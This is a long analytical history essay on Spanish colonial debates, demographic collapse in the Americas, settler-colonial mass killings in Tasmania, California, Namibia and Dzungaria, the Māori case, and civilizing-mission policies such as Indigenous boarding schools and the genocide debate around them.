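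Sepúlveda and Las Casas disagreed about how many people the Aztecs had sacrificed. Sepúlveda claimed 20,000 a year, and Las Casas said fewer than 50. Archaeologists have since found hundreds of skulls in a single rack in Mexico City, so Las Casas's figure was probably too low. But so many people died in the conquest that his argument holds even if the true figure was much higher.

The panel met again in 1551 and never issued a joint verdict. Some members took years to write their opinions, and most of these are lost. The judges may have had good reason to delay, since a ruling for Las Casas would have cast doubt on how Charles had acquired his silver, and one for Sepúlveda would have pleased the settlers who had just killed a viceroy. Both men claimed to have won. The royal censors refused Sepúlveda permission to print his book on the subject, but the Crown was licensing expeditions again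 by 1556.

Las Casas thought the pope had made Spain's kings overlords so that they could spread the faith, while native rulers kept their lands and offices under them. Even he, the most radical critic at Valladolid, never asked Spain to leave altogether. He wanted native rulers to have something like the position of the tributary kings of southern Iran under the Mongols.

### How many people died, and of what?

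Nobody counted the population before the conquest, and the highest estimate for the whole hemisphere is 13 times the lowest. Newson considers the lowest untenable and thinks few researchers would accept the highest.

| Region | Estimated population before conquest | Later population |
|---|---|---|
| All the Americas | 8.4 million to 112.5 million; Newson favours a middle figure of about 54 million | About 5.6 million in 1650 |
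| Central Mexico | 10 million to 25 million | About 1 million at the lowest point |
| Peru | About 9 million | 600,000 in 1620 |
| Hispaniola | 60,000 to 8 million | Almost none by the mid-sixteenth century |

In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 regional estimates to calculate that 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and that the population fell by 90 per cent over the next century. They attribute the loss to epidemics, though comparing population totals can't separate one cause from another. Robert H. Jackson (2024) objects that the usual 90 per cent figure relies on estimates of the population at contact, for which there is little concrete evidence.

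A recent study, *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, used DNA from 174 ancient skeletons to estimate how many people were having children, and concluded that earlier population totals in the hundreds of thousands were too high. According to the Florida Museum, the study's estimate was 10,000 to 50,000 people for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together. Las Casas had claimed three million for the region.

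A smaller starting population means fewer deaths, but it makes the settlers look more responsible for them. Livi Bacci (2003) explains this with a simple model in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*. Suppose 3,000 Spaniards live among 150,000 islanders who grow only what they eat, and each Spaniard consumes three times as much as an islander. Feeding the Spaniards takes 9,000 islanders, who must also eat. Together, the two groups use food equal to 13 per cent of what everybody else needs. If the Spaniards then send 12,000 men to the gold mines, another 12,000 people have to feed the miners, and the burden rises to 36 per cent, which means starvation.

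The same demands would take only 3 per cent with 1.5 million islanders. With 50,000, feeding the Spaniards would take about 44 per cent, before any digging began. Mexico had 20,000 Europeans and 3.3 million Indigenous people in 1570, so the burden there would be less than 4 per cent, even if the farmers produced no surplus. Livi Bacci presents these figures as an illustration, but they are consistent with the timing of the deaths. Most of Hispaniola's people had already died when the first well-documented smallpox epidemic arrived at the end of 1518, though earlier outbreaks may have gone unrecorded.

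On the mainland, disease probably killed far more people than anything else. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in 1519–20, and that the epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. These totals require a very large starting population, and some historians reject them. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* quotes one who denies that a third or more of the Aztecs died of smallpox in 1520.

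The cause of the two later epidemics, which the Aztecs' descendants called *cocoliztli*, is also uncertain. Acuna-Soto and colleagues attribute them to a native fever that rodents spread during a severe drought. Other researchers found *Salmonella* DNA in teeth from a cemetery linked to the 1545 outbreak, according to *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA*. If the fever was native, Europeans did not import the deadliest disease of the century, although the people who caught it were living under European rule.

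Battle deaths were a small part of the total in both great empires. Even where disease caused most of the deaths, Spanish policy affected how many people caught it and whether the population recovered. Labour drafts brought together men from scattered villages and then sent them home, sometimes infected. Newson adds that hunger, separation and despair lowered the birth rate, and that a decline of only 1 per cent a year halves a population in 70 years. The Crown's attempts to improve the Indians' lives could also be deadly. From the 1570s in the Andes and the 1590s in Mexico, officials moved survivors into compact towns to govern and instruct them, and crowding probably spread disease.

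### What protection remained?

Newson thinks the New Laws gave Indians "a degree of protection" that earlier generations had lacked, and that this helps to explain why regions colonized later avoided a disaster on the Caribbean scale. That is plausible but hard to show, because the later regions also had different populations, terrain and resources. Newson herself finds that laws can't explain most of the variation on the mainland. The same laws applied in the central Andean highlands and on the nearby coast, for instance, but the highland population fell to somewhat less than a third of its earlier size by 1571, while on the coast only about one person in 58 was left.

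Slavery shrank after 1542, but the mines still needed workers, so the state ran a forced labour system called *repartimiento* in Mexico and *mita* in Peru. Macmillan's *Indigenous Population Loss and Economic Exploitation* describes how officials made each community send a share of its people to work for a set period each year. From the 1570s the silver mines of Potosí alone took about 13,000 men a year. The Crown also slowly gained control of the encomiendas in the central regions and made Indians there pay tribute in cash instead of labour. This helped families whom an encomendero had used as servants, but many had to work for wages to pay it.

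Philip II's ordinances of 1573 replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification" and required explorers to win people over with trade and kindness. Tyler (1980) published them in *Indian cause in the laws of the Indies, Part II*. By 1573 Spain had held Mexico for half a century. The Crown made exceptions on the frontiers, where it still had territory to conquer. In 1608 Philip III allowed soldiers in Chile to enslave Mapuche rebels, although the New Laws had banned enslavement even for rebellion. The practice stayed legal until the 1670s.

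Local institutions gave more durable protection. Indigenous towns held land in common and had their own elected councils, usually drawn from the old nobility. From 1592 a special court in Mexico City, funded by a small annual levy on Indigenous households, heard Indians' complaints. Villages sued encomenderos, priests and one another in great numbers. They often lost, and a powerful neighbour might ignore a ruling against him, but thousands of people would hardly have kept paying for lawsuits that never worked. Spanish critics had helped to create a procedure that Indians could use themselves, and it remained in use long after the theologians had turned to other questions.

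The Spanish debate had the most effect where the king also stood to gain. Taking Indians away from private masters gave him taxpayers, and he learned from their complaints what his officials were doing. Where the critics' demands threatened silver or the settlers' loyalty, he backed down or found a substitute. But self-interest alone would not have led him to free slaves, because their owners hated him for it.

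By about 1550 the Taíno, the main people of Hispaniola, had lost everything the four tests measure. Most were dead, their villages were gone, and the few survivors lived among Spaniards and Africans. Taíno ancestry survives in the Caribbean, making up as much as about 14 per cent of the ancestry of present-day Puerto Ricans and Cubans, according to the genetic study.

The Nahuas of central Mexico, the people of the Aztec heartland, had also lost most of their population by 1600, mainly to disease. Their towns still held land, though less each decade as officials moved villages and Spanish estates expanded. The Nahuas had a real say in who ran their towns, but not in who governed Mexico. Friars had destroyed their temples and banned their public religion, but the Nahuas kept their language, wrote their town records in it, and used some of their customary law.

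## When did expanding states destroy the peoples whose land they wanted?

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that in settler colonialism, newcomers come to stay and want the land more than the labour of the people on it, so those people are in the way for as long as they remain. A Spanish encomendero lost income when his workers died, but a sheep farmer in Tasmania in the 1820s lost nothing when the people who had hunted on his land disappeared, because convicts tended his flocks.

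Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, used the term "logic of elimination" for the way settlers dissolve the native society and build their own on the land they take. He thought this could become genocidal but distinguished it from genocide, because a government can also end a people's claim to land by moving them to reserves, dividing their common land into private plots, or taking their children away to boarding schools. He called invasion "a structure", meaning that the pressure continues for generations after the fighting stops.

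The theory predicts that settlers will take land wherever they can. It is less useful for predicting when they will kill the owners, because it counts both massacres and schools meant to assimilate as elimination. Four cases of mass death, and a fifth in which the colonized people kept much more, help show what else mattered.

### Tasmania

Britain occupied Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, as a penal colony in 1803. The National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line* gives an Aboriginal population of up to 15,000 before colonization and fewer than 2,000 by about 1818. Other estimates of the pre-colonial population range from 800 to 20,000, so the early loss may have been much smaller. If the museum's figures are roughly right, most of the deaths came before the rush for farmland. Sealers and whalers had abducted women from the coast and brought new diseases, including sexually transmitted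 ones that reduced births.

Settlement then grew fast. *Routing a Rebellion or Crushing a Crime Wave?* (Calder 2008) reports that the colonial government granted 441,871 acres in 1823 alone. Farms spread across the country of the Mairremmener, a people of some twenty bands and perhaps 900 to 1,000 members, and blocked their routes between the coast and the highlands. Sheep displaced the kangaroos that the Mairremmener hunted. From about 1824 to 1831 the Mairremmener and their neighbours raided farms, while settlers and soldiers attacked their camps, in a conflict known as the Black War.

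Aboriginal fighters killed about 200 colonists, but nobody counted the Aboriginal dead. In the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014), the historian Lyndall Ryan estimates that four Aboriginal people died for every colonist killed, while the writer Keith Windschuttle claims that two colonists died for every Aboriginal person. These ratios imply about 800 and 100 Aboriginal deaths respectively. Windschuttle relied on killings that appear in written records, but stockmen who shot Aboriginal families had little reason to record it. *Black War* gives a more believable estimate of 600, within a range of 400 to 1,000.

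Civilians did much of this killing and had little to fear from the courts. In the north-west, according to the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict*, the manager of a company with a 250,000-acre grant was also the magistrate and paid little attention to the distant government's policies. Some of his employees said that killing Aboriginal people was justified to protect livestock.

The governor, George Arthur, had instructions from London to use "every means which kindness, humanity and justice can suggest". In April 1828 he ordered the Mairremmener out of the settled districts, though their leaders could apply for a passport to cross their own country once a year. Hardly any colonists spoke their language, so the Mairremmener can't have understood the order. That November he declared martial law against them, which Calder considers a licence to kill. The government offered £5 for each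 captured adult and £2 for each child.

In October 1830 Arthur sent more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a line, hoping to drive the remaining bands onto a peninsula. This "Black Line" cost over £30,000, about half the colony's revenue that year, and captured two people. But it frightened the survivors away from the farms. Recorded clashes fell from 222 in 1830 to 66 the following year, and the Colonial Office conceded that the operation had "not altogether failed". By then perhaps a hundred Mairremmener were alive. George Augustus Robinson, whom Arthur had appointed conciliator, persuaded most of the remaining bands to surrender, and the government moved about 200 people to Flinders Island. Most soon died there of disease and malnutrition, and only forty were left in 1847.

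In 1830 the colonial secretary, Sir George Murray, warned in a letter quoted in Creative Spirits' *An Indelible Stain?* that a policy aimed, even secretly, at the extinction of a native race would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government. But he did not recall Arthur or close the frontier to new farms. Arthur later wrote remorsefully about what had happened, as Reynolds (2012) notes in a chapter also titled "An Indelible Stain?"

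The University of Tasmania describes two recent books that judge the government more harshly. Tom Lawson calls the episode genocide and notes that colonists themselves spoke of "extermination", while Nick Brodie argues that Arthur's campaigns were far more organized than he admitted. The evidence that Arthur meant to remove Aboriginal people from their land is overwhelming, but the evidence that he wanted them dead is weaker, since he paid for live captives. Still, officials kept the survivors on Flinders Island for over a decade while deaths continued, and by then the deaths were predictable.

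### California

The United States took California from Mexico in the war of 1846–48, and the gold rush brought some 300,000 newcomers within a few years. UCLA's *An American Genocide*, which describes a book by the historian Benjamin Madley, reports that the Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873.

Madley counted the killings one by one, and USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* gives his totals for the same years as 370 massacres and between 9,492 and 16,094 people killed, probably more. Vigilantes killed about two-thirds of the people in the lower figure, and state militia and federal soldiers killed the rest. Newsweek recounts a case from the book in which four ranchers tracked a band of Yana to a cave and killed 30 of them, including children.

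These killings make up only 8 to 13 per cent of the population loss. Disease, hunger and falling births must explain most of the rest, but the government contributed to those too. On the Round Valley Reservation, federal officials expected Indian workers to live on 480 to 910 calories a day, and the ration later dropped to between 160 and 390. The reservations owned hundreds of cattle, which the Indians were not allowed to eat.

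In 1851 and 1852 federal commissioners negotiated eighteen treaties that would have reserved more than seven million acres for California's Indians, but the Senate rejected them all in secret session after California's politicians objected. Meanwhile the state legislature borrowed well over a million dollars for militia expeditions, and Congress repaid much of it. In 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect a war of extermination until the Indians were extinct. During the Civil War the federal army took over more of the campaigning. The North Coast Journal quotes a general's order to hang every captured Indian who had ever taken part in hostilities, though he told his men to spare women and children.

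In an interview in Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, Madley argues that perpetrators showed intent to destroy Indians as such and committed all five acts in the Genocide Convention. The historian Gary Clayton Anderson prefers "ethnic cleansing" for American policy in general because, he argues, the government usually aimed to remove Indians. His term fits the treaties and reservations better than the killings at the cave, since militiamen who killed infants were not trying to relocate them.

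California is also a difficult case for Wolfe's argument, because its settlers did want Indian labour. An 1850 state law let farmers hire convicted "vagrants" from the courts and keep Indian children as unpaid apprentices, and thousands of people were held in bondage this way. The demand for labour gave settlers a reason to keep some Indians alive, but it also led to killings, because kidnappers sometimes killed parents to take their children.

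### The Herero and Nama

The Herero, cattle herders in German South West Africa (now Namibia), rebelled in January 1904. They had lost pasture to settlers, and traders had seized their cattle for debt. Their fighters killed more than 120 Germans, mostly men. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to defeat the Herero and then negotiate. He thought destroying them would be a serious economic mistake because the colony needed them as herdsmen and labourers.

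Berlin gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha instead. In August Trotha attacked the Herero at the Waterberg plateau, but most of them, including women and children, broke out with their herds into the Omaheke desert. His troops pursued them, then held the waterholes along its edge. On 2 October he announced that his soldiers would shoot every Herero man found within German borders, armed or unarmed, and would drive women and children back or fire on them. In a separate order, he told his troops to aim over the heads of the women and children to make them run, though the only place they could run was into the desert.

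The order stood for about two months. Chancellor Bülow told Kaiser Wilhelm II that it was un-Christian, bad for the colony's economy and damaging to Germany's reputation. The chief of the general staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, sympathized with Trotha's aim but doubted that he could achieve it. The Kaiser gave way in December, and the army began to take prisoners. The Nama, who lived farther south and had fought on the German side, had rebelled in October. Soldiers put both the Herero and the Nama in camps and made them build railways and harbours. By the army's own figures, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners died between October 1904 and March 1907, mostly of hunger, cold, overwork and disease.

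Estimates of the Herero population before the war range from about 40,000 to 100,000, with 80,000 the most common. A 1911 count found about 15,000, not including those who had escaped to British territory. The Nama population fell from perhaps 20,000 to fewer than 10,000. No one knows how many Herero died of thirst and how many were shot by soldiers, but settlers killed few compared with the army, and the government paid for the whole campaign. In 2021 Germany called these events genocide "from today's perspective".

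The colonial government then confiscated nearly all the land of the Herero and Nama, banned them from owning cattle without permission, and made them carry passes and work for whites. Employers soon complained of a labour shortage. If settlers' economic interests had governed policy, Trotha would have stopped much sooner. The historian Isabel Hull attributes the killing mainly to the German army's habits, especially its insistence on annihilating an enemy in battle. When the Waterberg attack failed to do that, Trotha pursued the same goal by worse means. Hull's explanation fits the timing of the killing better than the desire for land does, although that desire had caused the rebellion.

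### The Dzungars

The Dzungars (also spelled Zunghars or Jungars) were western Mongols who ruled a large steppe empire in what is now northern Xinjiang and nearby areas. They had fought the Qing dynasty, the Manchu rulers of China, on and off since the 1690s. A civil war weakened them, and in 1755 the Qianlong emperor conquered them almost without a fight, with help from Amursana, a Dzungar noble who expected to rule the whole country. Qianlong instead divided the country into four and gave him one part, and Amursana revolted.

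Qianlong's response is well documented, and Pilkington summarizes it in *Zunghars*. The emperor's edicts were inconsistent about whom to spare. One exempted the old and weak, while another called for the death of all able men and gave the women to his troops as slaves. But he rewarded commanders who carried out massacres and punished those who merely took territory, so the safest course for an officer was to kill everyone. In autumn 1757 Qianlong reprimanded two generals for holding back. Patrols were still hunting refugees in the mountains the following year, and one reported reaching a hiding place by night and killing all but one of the men, women and children there.

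The available estimates disagree mostly about smallpox. The numbers of people below assume a population of 600,000.

| Historian | Killed | Died of smallpox | Survived in exile or slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen Lattimore | 50% (300,000) | 20% (120,000) | 30% (180,000) |
| Peter Perdue | 30% (180,000) | 40% (240,000) | 30% (180,000) |

Ilya Zlatkin, who worked mainly from Russian sources, thought that only 7 per cent survived. Such round percentages are rough guesses, and they have no separate category for hunger, although the Qing destroyed the herds on which the Dzungars lived. *The Qing Extermination of the Zünghars* (2023) lists famine as well as disease among the causes of the collapse, and adds that mass killing followed a failed attempt to incorporate the Dzungars into the empire. Levey (2014), in *Jungar Refugees and the Making of Empire on Qing China's Kazakh Frontier*, objects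 to accounts that cover only Qing violence, and follows the refugees who still mattered on the frontier in the 1760s and early 1770s. Even so, Pilkington has a strong case that the edicts meet the legal definition of genocide.

Qianlong destroyed the Dzungars because he wanted a secure frontier, and he justified it by saying that they had repeatedly submitted and then rebelled. Farmers were not pressing him for land, and colonists came afterwards, at the government's direction. He treated the Muslims of the oasis towns to the south, who had been Dzungar subjects, much more as an Ottoman sultan would have. According to Hamilton College's *China expands west*, the government wanted grain, silver and cotton cloth and had no policy of making the people culturally Chinese. Qianlong also accepted western Mongols who had no independent power. In 1771 he welcomed the Torghuts, close relatives of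 the Dzungars who had migrated back from the Volga, and gave them pasture.

### The Māori

British opinion had shifted by the time Britain annexed New Zealand. Curthoys (2018), in *Colonialism and Catastrophe, 1830*, dates the start of a debate about the morality of settler colonialism to around 1830, as statesmen recognized its effects in Australia. In 1837 a House of Commons committee affirmed that native peoples had "an incontrovertible right to their own soil" (quoted in So That We Remember, *December Twenty Nine*). Three years later British officials signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs, more than 500 of whom eventually signed it.

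The treaty's English and Māori versions didn't match. The chiefs gave up sovereignty in the English version, but in the Māori version, which nearly all of them signed, they granted the Crown *kāwanatanga* (governorship) and kept *tino rangatiratanga* (full chiefly authority) over their lands, villages and treasures. Under both versions, they were to keep their land for as long as they wished, and only the Crown could buy it.

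Granada's treaty failed within ten years because nobody could enforce it. The Māori were in a better position. In 1840 there were perhaps 80,000 Māori and about 2,000 Europeans in New Zealand, and decades of war among themselves had left the Māori with thousands of muskets and long experience of using them. They built earthwork forts that could withstand artillery. For about twenty years, the government generally had to buy Māori land, and the owners could refuse to sell.

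Relations between Māori and settlers in New Zealand changed as the settlers came to equal and then outnumber Māori. War broke out in Taranaki in 1860 over a disputed land sale, and in 1863 the governor, George Grey, invaded the Waikato, the heartland of a movement that had chosen a Māori king. Britain supplied most of the troops at first. The British government later brought its regiments home, partly because it was tired of paying for a war from which the settlers would get the land. Many Māori fought for the Crown, usually for their own tribes' reasons. The wars of 1845 to 1872 killed roughly 2,000 Māori and several hundred soldiers and settlers. The Māori king kept control of a large district in the North Island until the 1880s.

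New Zealand's colonial government confiscated more than three million acres, including land from some tribes that had stayed loyal. From 1865 a land court did greater damage by replacing communal ownership with individual titles. Buyers could then approach owners one at a time or ruin them with legal costs. By 1900 Māori held less than a fifth of the country. Their population had fallen to about 42,000 in 1896, mainly through disease and poverty, before it began to recover. Māori had four seats in parliament from 1867, far fewer than their numbers warranted. In 1877 a judge dismissed the Treaty of Waitangi as legally worthless.

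In 1835 two Māori tribes sailed to the Chatham Islands, home to about 1,700 Moriori, whose law forbade killing. The Moriori met in council and decided to offer peace rather than fight. The invaders killed around 300 of them and enslaved the others. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were alive, and in 1870 the colony's land court awarded nearly all the islands to the conquerors. The Moriori lost their land to people who had no state or racial doctrine and who had a use for their labour.

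### Where Wolfe's theory falls short

Wolfe was right that settlers were after land. In Tasmania, California, South West Africa and New Zealand, they took most of it and kept taking it after the fighting ended. But critics have found his theory too uniform. A constant drive to eliminate natives can't explain why the British government oversaw the Black Line in Tasmania and, within ten years, signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs.

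A second complaint is that settlers often exploited native workers as well, and sometimes moved from one policy to the other. California did both at once, and the Germans turned to forced labour after killing much of the workforce. White farmers in South Africa took most of the land and depended on the labour of the Africans they had taken it from. Davies (2023) argues in *The World Turned Outside In* that Wolfe's followers are confused in how they use Marx's idea of surplus populations, people for whom the economy has no regular work. In Marx, such people are useful to employers because they hold down wages, so being surplus is hardly reason enough for employers to want them gone.

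The historian Jean O'Brien makes a different criticism in Verso's *Forum on Patrick Wolfe*. If assimilation is another form of elimination, then a people who adopt some settler institutions to survive seem to be helping to destroy themselves. O'Brien gives the example of the Choctaw, who accepted individual plots of land and still preserved their identity. The Māori who sat in parliament, or learned to argue in the land court, were likewise trying to save what they could. Wolfe could reply that people can still make choices within a structure that makes all their options bad. That reply would defend his account of the settlers, but it wouldn't justify a history that leaves out what the Choctaw did.

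### What turned dispossession into destruction

| People | Lives | Land or homes | Religion, language and law | A say in their future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians by 1847 | Nearly all dead; the community descends from a few survivors | Lost | Mostly destroyed, though some traditions survived | None |
| California Indians by 1873 | About four-fifths fewer than in 1846 | Lost, apart from small reservations and refuges | Many languages and ceremonies survived; courts ignored their law | None |
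| Herero and Nama by 1911 | Probably most Herero and half the Nama dead | Lost almost entirely | Languages survived; the Germans abolished the chiefs' authority | None |
| Dzungars by the 1760s | At least two-thirds dead on most estimates | Lost | Largely destroyed; some survivors kept their language | None as a people |
| Māori by 1900 | Population about half that of 1840, mainly through disease | More than four-fifths lost | Language and much custom kept; land law replaced | Limited: four members of parliament and some local autonomy |

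The desire for land can't explain the differences in this table, since the settlers of New Zealand wanted land as badly as those of Tasmania. In all four cases of mass death, a rebellion or frontier war came before the worst killing, and officials or soldiers came to treat a whole people as the enemy. The Māori also fought, but they fared better. They could make a war expensive for years, retreat to country the army did not control, and find allies on the other side. The Herero had rifles too, but after losing one battle they could retreat only into a desert.

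Central governments had less consistent effects. The British government disapproved of extermination but let its governor carry on. The US government rejected the treaties and paid the militia. The German government appointed Trotha, then overruled him when tens of thousands of people were probably already dead. The emperor in Beijing was more ruthless than his generals. Distance from the capital therefore made killing easier for settlers whom the government might have restrained, but a strong central government gave no protection when the ruler himself wanted a people destroyed.

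The need for labour helped the Herero mostly after the killing. Leutwein and Bülow could cite it as a reason not to kill them, but it did not stop Trotha, who answered to the general staff and did not depend on Herero labour. Afterwards, the farmers who had taken the Herero's pasture had some use for the survivors as workers.

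## What did civilizing missions leave of the peoples they set out to improve?

Wolfe counted boarding schools for Indigenous children as a form of elimination, but many of the people who founded them thought they were saving lives. In 1819 the US Congress voted $10,000 a year to teach Indians "the habits and arts of civilization", with the stated aim of preventing their "final extinction". Over the next 150 years, many governments used similar reasoning to justify ruling or remaking other peoples. They believed that their subjects were backward, that education could change this, and that whoever provided it was entitled to rule in the meantime. The French called this their *mission civilisatrice*, or civilizing mission.

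### Ruling people for their own good

In 1835 the committee that spent the British government's education money in India was evenly split between members who wanted to teach in English and members who wanted to teach in Sanskrit and Arabic. The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay, who sat on the governor-general's council, argued for English in *Minute by the Hon'ble T. B. Macaulay*. He admitted that he knew neither Sanskrit nor Arabic, but wrote that he had never met a scholar of them who denied that "a single shelf of a good European library" was worth all the literature of India and Arabia.

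Macaulay had better evidence that Indians wanted to learn English. The government was paying 77 students in Calcutta a total of more than 500 rupees a month to study Arabic, while students of English paid fees. It also had 23,000 unsold volumes in Arabic and Sanskrit, while a private society sold seven or eight thousand English books a year at a profit. The stipends are weak evidence, since Oxford and Cambridge also paid scholars to read Greek. But many Indians clearly wanted English, which was the language of the people who handed out jobs.

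The government couldn't afford to teach everybody, so Macaulay proposed to train intermediaries, "a class of persons Indian in blood and colour, but English in tastes", who would pass on what they learned. He opposed any government support for converting Indians to Christianity. He also thought a more advanced nation need not let its pupils decide what to study. The governor-general, Lord William Bentinck, endorsed the minute, but he kept the old colleges open after thousands of Hindus and Muslims petitioned for them.

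John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that liberty suited only peoples who could improve through free discussion. Until then, despotism was legitimate "provided the end be their improvement" and it achieved that end. Two years later he added that a good despot would train his subjects to do without him. Mill knew how easily such rule went wrong, and warned that settlers were the last people who should have power over natives. But he left it to the despot to decide whether his subjects had improved enough, just as Vitoria had let a prince judge his own enemies.

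Mill disagreed with Macaulay about what improvement required. In 1836 he drafted a dispatch defending Sanskrit and Arabic scholarship, which the responsible minister blocked.

The former French prime minister Jules Ferry told parliament in July 1885 that superior races had rights over inferior ones because they had a duty to civilize them. He also wanted markets and naval bases. His rival Georges Clemenceau replied that German scholars had claimed to have proved that France was bound to lose the war of 1870 because the French were an inferior race, and that he had distrusted the idea of inferior races ever since.

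### How few became equals

Under a law of 1865, Algeria's Muslims were French subjects who could apply for citizenship. To get it, they had to give up Islamic law on marriage, divorce and inheritance, which most Muslims regarded as close to leaving Islam. Officials could also delay or refuse an application. Only 2,396 Muslims became citizens in the first fifty years, about one in 2,000 of the Muslim population. In 1870, by contrast, the government made about 35,000 Algerian Jews citizens by a single decree, without asking them to apply.

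The terms evidently put many Muslims off, but settlers also opposed easier ones. In 1936 the French government proposed giving the vote to some 21,000 Muslims, mainly educated men and former soldiers, without making them give up Islamic law. Settler mayors threatened to resign, and parliament never voted on the bill. Muslims outnumbered Europeans in Algeria by roughly six to one, so the settlers would have lost control if the civilizing mission had been completed.

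In 1936, about 80,000 of the roughly 15 million people in French West Africa were Africans with French citizenship. All but about 2,500 of them held it through four old coastal towns in Senegal, where people were citizens by birth. Africans without citizenship were subjects, whom an administrator could jail without trial or force to work on the roads. France abolished these powers and made all its subjects citizens in 1946. But when it gave Algeria an assembly the following year, it assigned half the seats to a mostly European electorate, and officials rigged the first elections for the other half.

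From the 1850s, Britain let Indians compete for high office through the Indian Civil Service entrance examination, but candidates had to travel to London to sit it, and in 1915 only about 5 per cent of the service was Indian. Disappointed members of the English-educated class that Macaulay had wanted to create became the leaders of the Indian National Congress, which eventually helped end British rule.

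In Canada, a law of 1857 offered the vote and a plot of land to Indian men who were educated, debt-free and of good character. In exchange, they had to give up their legal status as Indians. By 1876 just one man had qualified.

### Taking the children

Adults could refuse such offers, so governments turned to children. Canada's first prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told parliament in 1883 that an Indian child who lived at home might learn to read and write but would remain "simply a savage who can read and write". He wanted schools that kept children away from their parents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015) quotes this speech but gives a less generous account of the motive: if Canada absorbed every Indigenous person, it would have no more treaties to honour or reserves to protect.

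Churches ran most of the Canadian schools, and the government paid them too little. For decades, pupils spent much of the day on farm work, laundry and cooking to keep the schools going. Many teachers strapped children or washed their mouths out with soap for speaking their own languages. John Kistabish came home from a school in Quebec speaking French but no longer Algonquin. His parents spoke no French, so he couldn't tell them that he had been abused.

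Crowded dormitories and poor food made tuberculosis worse in Canada's residential schools. In 1907 Peter Bryce, the chief medical officer for Indian Affairs, published a survey in which fifteen schools reported on 1,537 pupils. Nearly a quarter of them had died. He later proposed turning the schools into sanatoria under his own control, but the government thought this would cost too much and the churches would object. Tuberculosis was also common on the reserves, so some of these children might have died even if they had stayed at home. But the government had known about the conditions in the schools for decades, and in the early 1940s pupils still died at almost five times the rate of other Canadian children.

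The United States used soldiers to fill its Indian boarding schools. *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report Vol. II* (Newland, 2024) reports that the army took 104 Hopi children from their families in Arizona in December 1890. Four years later, cavalry arrested 19 Hopi leaders who had refused to send more children, and the government held them on Alcatraz Island until September 1895.

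Australian officials placed Aboriginal children in missions, institutions and white families. A Western Australian law of 1905 made one official, the Chief Protector, the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child under 16. In 1937 a national conference agreed that people of part-Aboriginal descent should ultimately be absorbed into the white population. Officials preferred to take lighter-skinned children, whom they thought easier to assimilate. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Bringing them home* (2007), a guide to the findings of a national inquiry, describes how staff threw away letters between children and parents, then told the children that their families did not love them. Some witnesses to the inquiry had been happy in their adoptive families or, more rarely, in a children's home.

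| Country | Children | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1819–1969 | 18,624 identified by name in 417 federal schools; the real number was much higher | At least 973 in the government's count; 3,104 in the *Washington Post*'s |
| Canada, 1880s–1990s | At least 150,000 in 139 schools and residences | 3,201 found by 2015, some from before the 1880s; researchers verified 1,143 more names in 2025 |
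| Australia, 1910–1970 | Between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children | No comparable national count |

All the death counts are incomplete. Newland says the true American figure is higher. The Standard's *At least 3,100 Native Americans died in US boarding schools* (2024) reports that the *Post*'s investigation covered deaths from 1828 to 1970. Canada destroyed many of its records, and nearly half of the recorded deaths have no stated cause. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation's *Honouring a sacred commitment* (2025) announced the new Canadian names, but the Centre's register still leaves out day schools and any boarding school not covered by a legal settlement with former pupils. APTN News' *NCTR announces 400 names added to missing registrar at NDTR ceremony* reports an estimate of 6,000 deaths and says experts think the number could be much higher.

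Removal also failed by the standard Mill had set. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Bringing them home* (2012), a page of replies to common objections, cites studies in which people taken as children did no better in education, employment or income than those who stayed, and were twice as likely to have been arrested more than once in the previous five years. Officials did not choose the children at random, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removal, but it shows no sign of the promised benefit.

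Some people at the time doubted that removing Aboriginal children from their families was kind. In 1927 the Aboriginal activist Fred Maynard demanded that the premier of New South Wales leave children with their parents. In 1950 a senior official in the Northern Territory warned that he could hardly imagine a practice more likely to draw accusations of human rights violations.

### The dispute over genocide

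The Canadian commission called the policy "cultural genocide", meaning the destruction of the institutions and practices that allow a group to continue as a group. This is not a crime under the Genocide Convention. The Australian inquiry went further in 1997 and found genocide in the legal sense. It reasoned that the Convention covers the forcible transfer of children, and that officials had wanted Aboriginal people to disappear as a distinct group, even if they also believed they were helping the children.

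The Genocide Convention doesn't require killing, so the objection that nobody set out to kill the pupils fails as a matter of law. Nelson Voice's *Are Canadians being misled about the fate of residential school children?* makes a version of this objection, arguing that the idea of a "genocide without murder victims" is illogical.

It is harder to settle what "destroy" means in the Genocide Convention. International courts have generally taken it to mean physical or biological destruction. On this reading, wanting a people to merge into the majority isn't genocidal, because a child raised to speak English is still alive. But it is then hard to see why the Convention lists child transfer. In 2015 the International Court of Justice suggested that taking a group's children can show an intent to destroy it physically, because the group may be unable to renew itself.

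This reasoning fits the Australian adoptions better than the North American boarding schools, whose surviving pupils mostly went home eventually and had children in their own communities. But in 1997 Australia's High Court rejected a genocide claim in a case about the Northern Territory, holding that the law in question let officials take children only for their welfare and so did not authorize acts intended to destroy a group. The inquiry and the court gave benevolent purposes very different weight, although the court was interpreting a statute and the inquiry was judging what officials had done.

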